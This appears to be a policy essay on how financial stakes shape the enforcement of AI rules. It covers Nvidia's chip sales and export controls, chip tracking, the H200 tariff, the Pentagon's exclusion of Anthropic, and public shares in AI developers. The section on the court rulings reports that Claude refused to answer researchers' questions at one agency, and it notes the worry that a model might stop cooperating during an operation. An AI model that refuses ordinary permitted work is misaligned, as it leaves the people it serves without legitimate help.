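Nvidia reported $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue for the three months to 25 October 2026, more than double the $51.2 billion for the same quarter a year earlier (Nvidia, 2025). Data centres brought in about 93% of its sales, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Nvidia had also committed to $390 billion of supplies and manufacturing capacity, up from $119 billion six months earlier, so a sudden fall in demand would leave it with very large bills.

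China is now a small part of this business. In the fiscal year to January 2025, Nvidia's sales there were about $17 billion, or 13% of revenue, according to its annual report. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to Chinese customers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026). That was about 2% of revenue. Nvidia then said it had stopped these shipments but did not explain why, and it left them out of its forecast.

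Nvidia also invests in its customers. In September 2025 it announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. In February 2026 it committed $30 billion to OpenAI's funding round. Nvidia also agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which planned to use Nvidia's systems for the first time, starting with one gigawatt of computing capacity.

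In 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models that anyone can download (Ekonomist, *Yapay zeka rüzgarı sürüyor*, 2026). The price was $12.93 billion (The Next Web, *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*, 2026). As the site's owner, Nvidia would have to take down a dangerous open model if a rule required it, but it would have a reason to hesitate because it sells the chips people use to run downloaded models.

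The decision rule gives very different answers for one developer and for the whole industry. Suppose a regulator ordered Nvidia to stop supplying OpenAI for three months. Demand exceeds supply, so Nvidia could sell most of those chips to other buyers, and R would be small. If the order cut OpenAI's value by 5%, a $30 billion holding would lose $1.5 billion. Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in net income in one quarter, so it could easily bear that loss. Amazon would lose several times as much by halting Anthropic.

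A three-month pause in chip sales to all data centres would cost Nvidia $107.6 billion in revenue. At its gross margin of about 75%, that is roughly $80 billion in lost profit, and it would still owe its suppliers. Nvidia could therefore be fairly willing to enforce a rule against a single offender but very unwilling to enforce one that limited everybody.

### Nvidia's case against kill switches

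In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It argues that Nvidia's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". A hidden way to disable a chip is a vulnerability, whoever it is meant for, and hackers would look for it. The chips run in medical scanners, air-traffic systems and self-driving cars, so an attacker who found the switch could do a lot of damage.

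Reber's example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with built-in access for the government. Researchers found flaws that let people tamper with it, and the built-in access undermined users' trust. He accepts features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, because they are optional software under the owner's control.

The Chinese and American governments had both put pressure on Nvidia. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that China's internet regulator claimed the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, contained a backdoor. A press report reposted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* interpreted Nvidia's post on backdoors as aimed at American lawmakers, who wanted tracking technology in chips. Nvidia had a commercial reason to object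 as well as a technical one, since Chinese customers would hardly want chips that an American agency could track or switch off.

The security argument against remote disabling is strong. Someone who stole a single key could shut down hospitals and power companies as well as a smuggler's data centre. The argument is much weaker against location checks, because a signed reply gives nobody control over the chip. A check could leak information about where chips are, but that risk is smaller and designers could limit it.

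Nvidia's own products support this distinction. Later in 2025 it described optional monitoring software that reads data from customers' chips but cannot change how they work. In November 2026 Nvidia made a version of this software, Fleet Intelligence, compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States. The software lets these companies verify the identity and location of their chips for American audits. An industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

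The new requirement is still limited. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software uses communication delays to judge location, but TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia has not disclosed its exact method or a timetable. Cryptographic proof of a chip's identity works only on the two newest generations, which excludes the H200. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has also not disclosed any penalty for customers who refuse. At the time of the announcement, the software covered just over 100,000 chips, and about 600,000 H200s were reportedly in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter mainland China.

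Nvidia changed its position under pressure. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned for 11 days in November over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under American investigation for possibly diverting chips to China. Nvidia announced the requirement three days before Huang testified publicly to the Senate. In the decision rule's terms, the expected penalty for inaction had risen sharply, and the cost of acting had fallen because Nvidia earned little in China and had more orders than it could fill.

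### The Chip Security Act and related bills

The sponsors of the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, reply to the industry that voluntary compliance has not stopped smuggling. Representative Bill Huizenga said some companies claimed to know nothing about smuggled chips, but the diversion continued, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, argued that location checks would protect American industry and jobs and limit adversaries' access to computing, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports.

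The sponsors also made concessions. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 for a version of the bill that, according to ZDNet Korea, did not require companies to build in location tracking or remote disabling. Existing security practices could count as compliance, and the commerce secretary could waive some requirements that would harm American competitiveness. Moolenaar's committee nevertheless described the bill as requiring location verification.

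The latest text seems to fall between these descriptions. Eastland reports that the text would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Software such as Fleet Intelligence might meet that requirement, in which case a company that profits from the sales would partly control the audit evidence.

By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century, but none of the bills had become law.

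| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to track or monitor advanced chips sent abroad |
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China for at least 18 months |
| Match Act | Press allies, after a period of negotiation, to restrict sales of chip-making equipment to China |

The Trump administration had commented on the drafts but had not endorsed them by mid-November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Match Act would hurt ASML more than the other two bills would hurt Nvidia, since ASML expected about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. An earlier draft of the act banned equipment makers from servicing restricted machines in China, but lawmakers had already softened that part to require American permission instead.

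A year earlier, Nvidia, with White House support, had successfully lobbied lawmakers to drop a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, from the previous defence act. The measure would have given American customers first claim on advanced chips. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, said Nvidia had spent $5 million on the campaign. By November 2026, Nvidia was saying it had always supported "first and best access" for customers in the United States and allied countries.

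### A government share of chip sales

The US government decides which chips Nvidia may sell to China, and since 2025 it has also sought a share of the revenue. The Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, then reversed its decision three months later (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences.

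Critics objected that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees for licence applications. Later that month Nvidia told investors that the government had not issued a regulation to carry out the arrangement. There was also little revenue to share, because Beijing discouraged companies from buying the H20. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of the chips in the quarter to October 2025, so a 15% share would be about $7.5 million.

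In December 2025 President Trump announced in a post that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, and that 25% would go to the United States. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) quotes the post. The Commerce Department published the detailed rule on 15 January 2026. Under the rule, officials would review each licence application case by case instead of presuming they would refuse it. Shipments to China could not exceed half the number of chips sold to American customers for domestic use, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.

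The government collects its 25% as a tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and Nvidia had to send the chips through the United States so that the government could charge the tariff, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). An import tax presumably avoids the constitutional ban on export taxes in form, although these chips are imported only to be exported again. If the tariff applied to the full $2.4 billion of licensed chip sales in the quarter to October 2026, it raised about $600 million.

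Giving the government a share of chip sales can change its licensing decisions even when the danger stays the same. Suppose a Chinese company applies to buy 100,000 chips at $25,000 each, or $2.5 billion in total. Officials estimate the harm to national security at $500 million and the benefit to American industry at $200 million.

| | No share | 25% share |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to American industry | $200m | $200m |
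| Payment to the government | $0 | $625m |
| Harm to national security | −$500m | −$500m |
| Net result of approval | −$300m | +$325m |

Officials who follow these numbers would refuse the licence if the government took no share of the sale price, but with the share they approve it unless they estimate the harm at more than $825 million. That estimate is a matter of judgement, so a government that wants the money may also come to believe a lower one. Ordinary taxes on company profits create the same kind of incentive, but taking a quarter of the sale price makes it much stronger.

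A pollution tax is supposed to match the damage, but nothing in the H200 terms links the 25% charge to an estimate of harm. Economists might still defend the charge as similar to a pollution tax, since it makes a harmful sale more expensive and so reduces the number of sales. The officials who review licences don't keep the money, so the incentive works mainly through the politicians above them.

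### The administration's case and its record

The administration defends the sales on competitive grounds. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, said that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express. Huang had argued that keeping American companies out of China would help their Chinese competitors. On this view, Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia's chips remain dependent on the United States instead of helping to pay for a domestic alternative. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, opposed a bill to tighten licensing and endorsed the complaint that it would limit the president's freedom to act.

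The approvals partly support the claim that officials were selective. By 11 May 2026 the bureau had approved 879,868 chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). At the assumed price of $25,000, the approved chips would bring the government about $5.5 billion, and approving the rest would have added roughly $16 billion. A government interested only in revenue would have approved more. But the approved buyers included Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, which the Defense Department has identified as having ties to the Chinese military.

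Beijing held back sales more than Washington did, because it wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that very few H200s had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent began in August under China's own import licences (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). The American policy is hard to judge by its results, because the revenue and the security risk were both smaller than the approvals allowed.

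The administration did act against Nvidia's interests in November 2026. A new rule was meant to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in third countries, and required licences for exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year, The Vanguard USA reports. Nvidia expected no effect on its total revenue because other customers were waiting for the same chips. The government was willing to restrict sales, but it did so during a public scandal, and the restriction may have cost Nvidia very little.

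### Smuggling and the agency that polices it

Transformer cites plenty of evidence that AI chips have been diverted, although Huang said in 2025 that there was none. A Financial Times investigation found that $1 billion of Nvidia's chips had secretly reached China in three months, and the New York Times found vendors openly selling controlled chips at a market in Shenzhen. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that smugglers usually import chips legally into a country such as Malaysia, relabel them and send them on, after which the company that bought them disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to about 10,000.

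Nvidia's total revenue was $46.7 billion in the quarter to July 2025, so $1 billion would be about 2% of a quarter's sales. That is small for Nvidia but enough to supply a serious AI developer. The first buyer pays Nvidia wherever the chips end up, so Nvidia loses a sale if it catches a smuggler early, unless a legitimate customer is waiting.

American prosecutors have brought several cases over chip exports. In November 2025 they announced charges over chips sent to China through Thailand and Malaysia. In March 2026 they charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips, Asianet Newsable reports. ZDNet Korea identifies one of the accused as a co-founder of Supermicro, which builds servers around Nvidia's chips. If the charges are true, the smuggling involved a senior figure at an established American supplier as well as anonymous shell companies.

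The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces the controls, is small for this job. Congress gave it about $191 million for the 2025 fiscal year, while Nvidia's profit averaged more than $700 million a day in the quarter to October 2026. The bureau has to track chips through distributors in many countries, which partly explains the interest in checks built into the chips. The tariff may have raised $600 million in a quarter, about three times the bureau's annual budget, but that money doesn't automatically go to the bureau.

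The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would give whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The Senate passed the bill in May 2026 and sent it to the House. These rewards would give employees of chip makers and distributors a reason to report sales that their employers would rather not question.

More money would not change the bureau's position inside the Commerce Department, which also promotes American exports and so has something close to the dual mandate described earlier. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly that his department had wanted restrictions on Megaspeed and that Commerce, which was in charge, had delayed them. The dispute may partly reflect rivalry between two cabinet members, but the department that promotes exports was still slower to restrict a major buyer than the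 department responsible for sanctions wanted.

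## Governments that buy from and invest in AI companies

Besides licensing chip exports, the American government buys AI, which gives it leverage over developers without any new law. It has also begun to acquire shares in technology companies, which gives it a financial interest like Amazon's or Nvidia's. In 2026 the Pentagon used its buying power to press a developer to drop limits on military use, and the White House considered taking shares in AI companies.

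### Safety terms in purchase contracts

When an agency wants to buy AI, it publishes its requirements, which can include test results, a security certificate or a promise to report accidents. A company must accept these terms to win the contract. If it later breaks one, the agency can withhold payment, end the contract or stop buying from the company. A developer therefore has more to lose from breaking a contract than from breaking the voluntary accord that several developers signed at the White House in September 2026. Main contractors often have to pass the same terms on to their own suppliers, so the terms can also bind firms that never deal with the government.

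Contracts bind only the companies that want the government's business, and they cover only the product it buys. If a developer sells the same model to everyone, a test that one agency demands also protects other customers. But developers can make separate versions for the government. Anthropic has supplied Claude Gov to national-security users since March 2025, under different terms from the public version.

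The Office of Management and Budget, which sets purchasing policy for federal agencies, issued general rules for buying AI in April 2025. Agencies must stop suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent, avoid becoming dependent on one supplier, and require testing and monitoring for high-impact uses such as decisions about benefits. A July 2025 executive order added that language models sold to agencies should be truthful and free of ideological bias. These rules are mostly about how well AI serves the government, and they don't address whether a model could endanger people outside it. The April rules also exempt national-security systems.

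In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed his department, which now calls itself the Department of War, to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. The clause restricts the supplier's safety terms rather than the product.

### What Anthropic and the Pentagon each wanted

American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, and Anthropic had loosened its terms for them. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the permitted uses included foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Anthropic still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon did not object to these limits at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and,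 in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

In autumn 2025 the department and Anthropic began discussing a wider deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses" of Claude by the department and its contractors. Anthropic agreed to remove most restrictions but kept the same two prohibitions. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written to address what AI made possible, so a promise to obey the law would not be enough.

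Anthropic could not directly see how the department used Claude, and it had no technical means of blocking a prohibited use. If the department had broken either prohibition, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from a journalist, as Microsoft did with Unit 8200.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the department, its affiliates or any other agency. Hegseth also raised the Defense Production Act, an emergency law that he said might allow him to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since together they imply that the company is both a danger to national security and essential. Amodei refused on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another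 supplier.

On the afternoon of 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth told defence contractors to stop all business with the company, even if it was unrelated to the military. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March. Three days later his chief information officer ordered the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

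The $200 million agreement would have given the Pentagon little leverage by itself. It was worth at most $100 million a year, while Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon alone average about $11 billion a year. The designation threatened much more of Anthropic's business because it affected other companies' purchases. Anthropic gave the courts evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

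### What rival suppliers did

Hegseth had told Amodei that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. Hours after Trump's order, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its own models on the Pentagon's classified network. It accepted wording that allowed all lawful purposes, though it said the contract still ruled out domestic mass surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described a fast-tracked migration to other companies' models, some tuned for military use.

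Employees of OpenAI and Google filed, in their personal capacities, a brief supporting Anthropic, and four technology trade associations filed another. The trade associations had an interest in the outcome because their members also sell to the government and write their own terms of service.

Because the military could use other companies' models, p in the decision rule was small. Anthropic's refusal probably affected which company's model the military used more than what the military could do. A joint refusal by all the leading developers would have had more effect, but each could gain a customer by selling to the military when the others refused.

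### Two statutes, two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws, which define a supply-chain risk differently.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |
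| Effect | Permanent injunction against the broader ban | The Pentagon may exclude Claude from its contracts |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum. Its lawyers had since conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and no longer claimed that Anthropic could access the model once the military had installed it. Their remaining argument was that officials couldn't trust the company. Lin found this hard to reconcile with the officials' conduct, because they had kept negotiating after the designation and told Anthropic that a deal was "very close". She accepted that the department could choose any vendor, but held that it could not punish Anthropic across the economy.

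The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the exclusion during the case, citing the active military conflict with Iran and the fairly limited financial harm to one company. In September the majority asked only whether Hegseth's determination was reasonable. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and on Anthropic's statement that a possible military operation would violate its terms. Lives could be at stake if the model stopped cooperating during an operation, and the majority held that the law does not require bad intent. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought it did.

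The evidence of refusals looks thin. It appears to concern the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude rather than the government one, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. The evidence about the contract is better. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority concluded that Anthropic was excluded because it refused a specific contract term, not because of its public advocacy. Lin had concluded nearly the opposite from the same facts.

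On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The exclusion stands in the meantime. The government needed to win only one of the two cases to create risks for contractors that rely on Claude (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

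### Who should decide what is lawful

The Pentagon argues that voters choose the people who command the military, while nobody outside a company chooses its chief executive. Congress writes the laws on force and surveillance, courts interpret them, and the president answers for how the military acts within them. A supplier that adds its own limits takes some of these decisions away from people whom voters can remove. Hegseth said that no vendor should hold a veto over his department. A practical worry is that a supplier might object in the middle of an operation if it reads its terms differently from the military.

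Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, repeated the argument on television on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. In the interview, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he pointed out that the companies in the department's supply chain develop weapons, and said that Anthropic is a risk to that supply chain if its terms stop them from using Claude for that work. The restriction he described is broader than the two prohibitions in the court record.

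Amodei publicly accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He claimed only the right to decline to sell Claude for uses he thought it could not perform safely. Makers of other products routinely do this, and dissatisfied buyers buy from someone else. His argument is a good one against the designation, which went well beyond switching suppliers, but a weaker one against the "any lawful use" clause, because a buyer is also free to set its own terms.

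The disagreement depends largely on whether existing law is adequate. A company that forbids lawful surveillance is overruling Congress if Congress has already considered what AI can do with data about Americans. If Congress has not, allowing "all lawful uses" leaves the decision to the officials who want to use the system, and voters have not really had a say. Only Congress can properly fill that gap in the law, though a supplier's refusal might draw attention to it.

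As a buyer, the Pentagon demanded looser terms and punished the supplier that refused. People who propose procurement as a safety tool usually imagine a government that demands stricter terms than the market would supply. The Pentagon wants military advantage from AI, so it sees a limit on use as a disadvantage even when the limit would prevent accidents. A health service buying a diagnostic tool would weigh this differently, because it would have to treat the patients the tool harmed.

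A later administration could use the same power to promote safety. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* notes that the ruling may extend the law from hostile suppliers to domestic ones whose restrictions conflict with the government's needs. If so, the Pentagon could perhaps exclude, at least from its own systems, a developer whose model had deceived its users or failed a security test. It would then have to give up the model, which is not easy. The military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed, according to the same account of Michael's interview, and moving classified work to other suppliers took more than six months.

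### Public shares in AI companies

The federal government, which already takes a share of some chip sales to China, has also become an investor in Intel. In August 2025 President Trump called for the resignation of Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, over his past ties to China. Days later Trump announced a deal in which the government committed $8.9 billion for 9.9% of Intel's shares and took no board seat. The stake was worth as much as $61 billion before falling to about $41 billion by autumn 2026, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*.

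The US government has considered taking shares in companies that train frontier models, unlike Intel, which makes chips. In July 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) described talks in which OpenAI had reportedly raised the idea of a 5% holding. According to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that other leading developers put a similar share into a government-run fund so that the public would gain as AI grew. The Indian Express' *The Indian government should not invest in AI companies* cites a less generous explanation from the Financial Times, whose sources thought OpenAI wanted good relations with the administration and less political trouble before it sold shares to the public.

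Trump has been open to the government taking stakes in AI companies but has not committed to it. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that he said public ownership of AI companies "would be a beautiful thing" and later answered "I might" when Time magazine asked about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. In November he said he had also considered taking a stake in Nvidia. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reports that he told CNBC he would have "loved" one but worried about legal problems such as accusations of insider trading.

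The president personally owns tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares, and his White House helped to get Jensen Huang reinstated as the company's chief executive. His spokesman says outside institutions manage the investments and denies any conflict. He still has a conflict of interest under the OECD's definition. If the state owned the shares, the situation would be closer to a dual mandate.

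Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, would go much further by requiring the large AI companies to give 50% of their equity to a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. His purpose differs from Altman's, because a half share would give the public a large part of the profits and, if the shares carried votes, decisive influence over how the companies behave.

India's government is expected to take 1% to 2% of Sarvam, an Indian AI start-up, in return for subsidising its computing costs. The subsidy covered 40% of a bill of 2.47 billion rupees for six months' use of Nvidia chips, or a little under 1 billion rupees. The amounts are tiny beside OpenAI's, but the ministry that would hold the shares also writes India's AI rules and distributes the subsidy, and government departments are among the subsidised companies' customers.

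### What a delay would cost a state shareholder

OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion in autumn 2026. If the government owned part of the company and a regulator delayed a new model long enough to cut that valuation by 10%, the government's stake would lose a tenth of its value.

| Public stake in OpenAI | Value at $1.4tn | Loss from a 10% fall |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $70bn | $7bn |
| 50% | $700bn | $70bn |

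At 5%, the delay would cost the public $7 billion, about 37 times the yearly budget of the bureau that enforces the chip controls. A regulator who proposed it could expect the Treasury to object. But $7 billion is not much for the federal government, whose Intel shares had recently fallen $20 billion from their peak within weeks.

A government also has much more to lose from an accident than Amazon has. In the earlier worked example, only $50 billion of a $10 trillion harm fell on the cloud provider. If most of that harm fell on Americans and the government counted it, accepting a $7 billion loss would be worthwhile even if doing so lowered the chance of the disaster by less than a tenth of a percentage point. So a small stake should not stop a government that takes such a danger seriously from acting on it. The stake is more likely to matter when officials are unsure whether the danger is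 real, or when the harm would come after they had left office.

If the public owned a share in every leading developer, as Altman suggested, the state would, like Nvidia, lose less money from punishing one offender than from slowing all developers. If a regulator halted only OpenAI, some of its customers would move to Anthropic, and the public's shares in Anthropic would rise. A limit on all developers at once would bring no such offsetting gain. If Anthropic were worth the same $1.4 trillion as OpenAI, 5% of both companies would be worth $140 billion, and a delay that cut both valuations by 10% would cost the public $14 billion.

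### Arguments over public ownership

In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Yash Kalash (2026) makes a cautious case for public stakes in AI companies. Kalash argues that these companies ask the public to rely on them for systems that may shape schools, courts, jobs and defence, and that many people don't trust them. If citizens owned a small share, they would gain from AI's growth, and the companies could argue that they were returning part of what they took from society. Money from the stakes might pay for retraining, computing for universities and small firms, or the energy supplies that data centres strain. Governments already give developers public computing, contracts and help with electricity, so Kalash thinks they can reasonably ask for something in return.

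He also sees that a developer might treat the shares as insurance against regulation, because giving up a small stake in a very valuable company could cost less than an antitrust case or a strict liability law. If the Financial Times's sources are right about OpenAI's motives, the proposal was at least partly meant as such insurance.

In The Korea Herald, Michael Bloomberg, founder of the financial-data company Bloomberg, argues that the danger of governments owning shares in AI companies outweighs any benefit. Once a government owns shares, he writes, political connections start to decide who succeeds, and regulation becomes corrupt. Large firms already shape rules to keep out small ones, and a regulator with shares in the large firms would have a reason to help. If the companies failed, taxpayers would have to rescue them. Bloomberg also worries about speech, because a government that owned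 part of a developer might press it to change its model's answers about politics.

Adam Thierer reaches a similar conclusion in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), though his argument starts from competition. Officials who co-owned AI systems would have to choose which companies and technical approaches to support, and he doubts they would choose as well as a market does. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, compares the government to a referee with a stake in one of the teams.

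Bloomberg and Thierer would both rather tax AI companies than own them, but taxes also give the state an interest in the companies' growth. The federal tax on corporate profits is 21%. If OpenAI's $1.4 trillion valuation reflects the profits that investors expect after tax, and the United States taxed all of the underlying profits at the full rate, the tax payments would be worth about $370 billion today. A 10% fall in the valuation would then cost the government about $37 billion in future tax, about five times what it would lose on a 5% shareholding. Companies claim deductions and earn money abroad, so the true figure is lower, but it is still large.

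Still, shares seem more likely than taxes to distort decisions about a particular company. Taxes apply to every developer and every other industry, so officials gain little by favouring one firm. Shares in one developer rise in value when the government buys from it or burdens its rivals. Their price is also public, so a president can claim credit when it rises.

Kalash would keep the shares away from anyone who makes decisions about AI. A separate public fund would hold them, and no ministry that regulates, buys or uses AI would manage it. The fund would have few votes or none, and would either avoid board seats or give them to independent trustees with a narrow financial brief. State ownership would not exempt a company from antitrust, liability or safety law, and the state would not promise to rescue it. The Takshashila Institution researcher who wrote in the Indian Express would add a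 published date for selling each holding and yearly disclosure of its value. He would prefer that India take no shares and recover its money through repayable advances.

Such a fund would make it harder for officials to steer the company, or for the company to bargain with its own regulator. Politicians would still care about the share price, particularly if the fund paid dividends to citizens. A 5% stake would probably pay too little to sway many voters, because a yearly payout of 4% on $70 billion comes to about $8 per American. A 50% stake would pay about $80 each from OpenAI alone, and several hundred dollars per family if the other large developers contributed. A safety rule that reduced payments of that size might become unpopular, however independent the fund was of ministers.

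The government's Intel stake provides little evidence on whether owning shares in a developer affects how officials treat it. The government has held the stake for more than a year, but no safety rule for frontier models has yet brought its interest as a shareholder into conflict with its duty to regulate. The Pentagon's campaign against Anthropic is suggestive, since the government owned no shares in the company and its officials showed no concern for the share price. Michael renewed his criticism while Anthropic's shares were falling back towards their offer price after an early rise of nearly 40%. An administration that owned 5% of the company might have asked him to wait. That would have been better for Anthropic, but it would also have shown how a stake can soften an official's treatment of a developer.

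### Growth and tax revenue

A government that owns no shares and buys no AI still depends on AI investment if that investment is a large part of economic growth. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that spending on information-processing equipment and software was about 4% of American output in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth. The rest of the economy grew at an annual rate of about 0.1%.

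The economy could still have grown without AI. Furman's category includes ordinary computers and software, and much of the equipment is imported, which reduces its net contribution to growth. Without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and other businesses would have invested more. But a president who restricted AI development in 2025 would have risked a weak economy within months, and nobody could have measured how much the restrictions reduced the danger.

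Some local governments depend on data centres for revenue. Loudoun County, Virginia, has the largest concentration of data centres in the world, and they supply more than a third of the county's general fund revenue. State governments often gain less than the size of the buildings suggests, because they compete for data centres by offering tax breaks. Texas estimated that its sales-tax exemption for data centres would cost about $1 billion in 2025.

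### The Texas pause

Texas acted against this interest in August 2026. Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican who had previously welcomed the AI industry, ordered an audit of all data centres seeking to join the state's electricity grid (Cobler 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). The grid operator, ERCOT, responded the same day by halting approvals for data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more to switch on, and by suspending its first joint study of large new users. On 21 September, Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres and promised to work with the next legislature to end their financial incentives, according to Fox 26 Houston's *Gov. Abbott orders pause for all data centers*.

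Abbott had reasons to act that an AI safety regulator usually lacks. The expected harms were higher bills, an unstable grid, air pollution and heavy water use during a drought, and they would fall on identifiable Texans who could vote in November. Opposition had grown all year among Democrats and Republicans. In the decision rule, L was large for him personally, and voters could impose F themselves.

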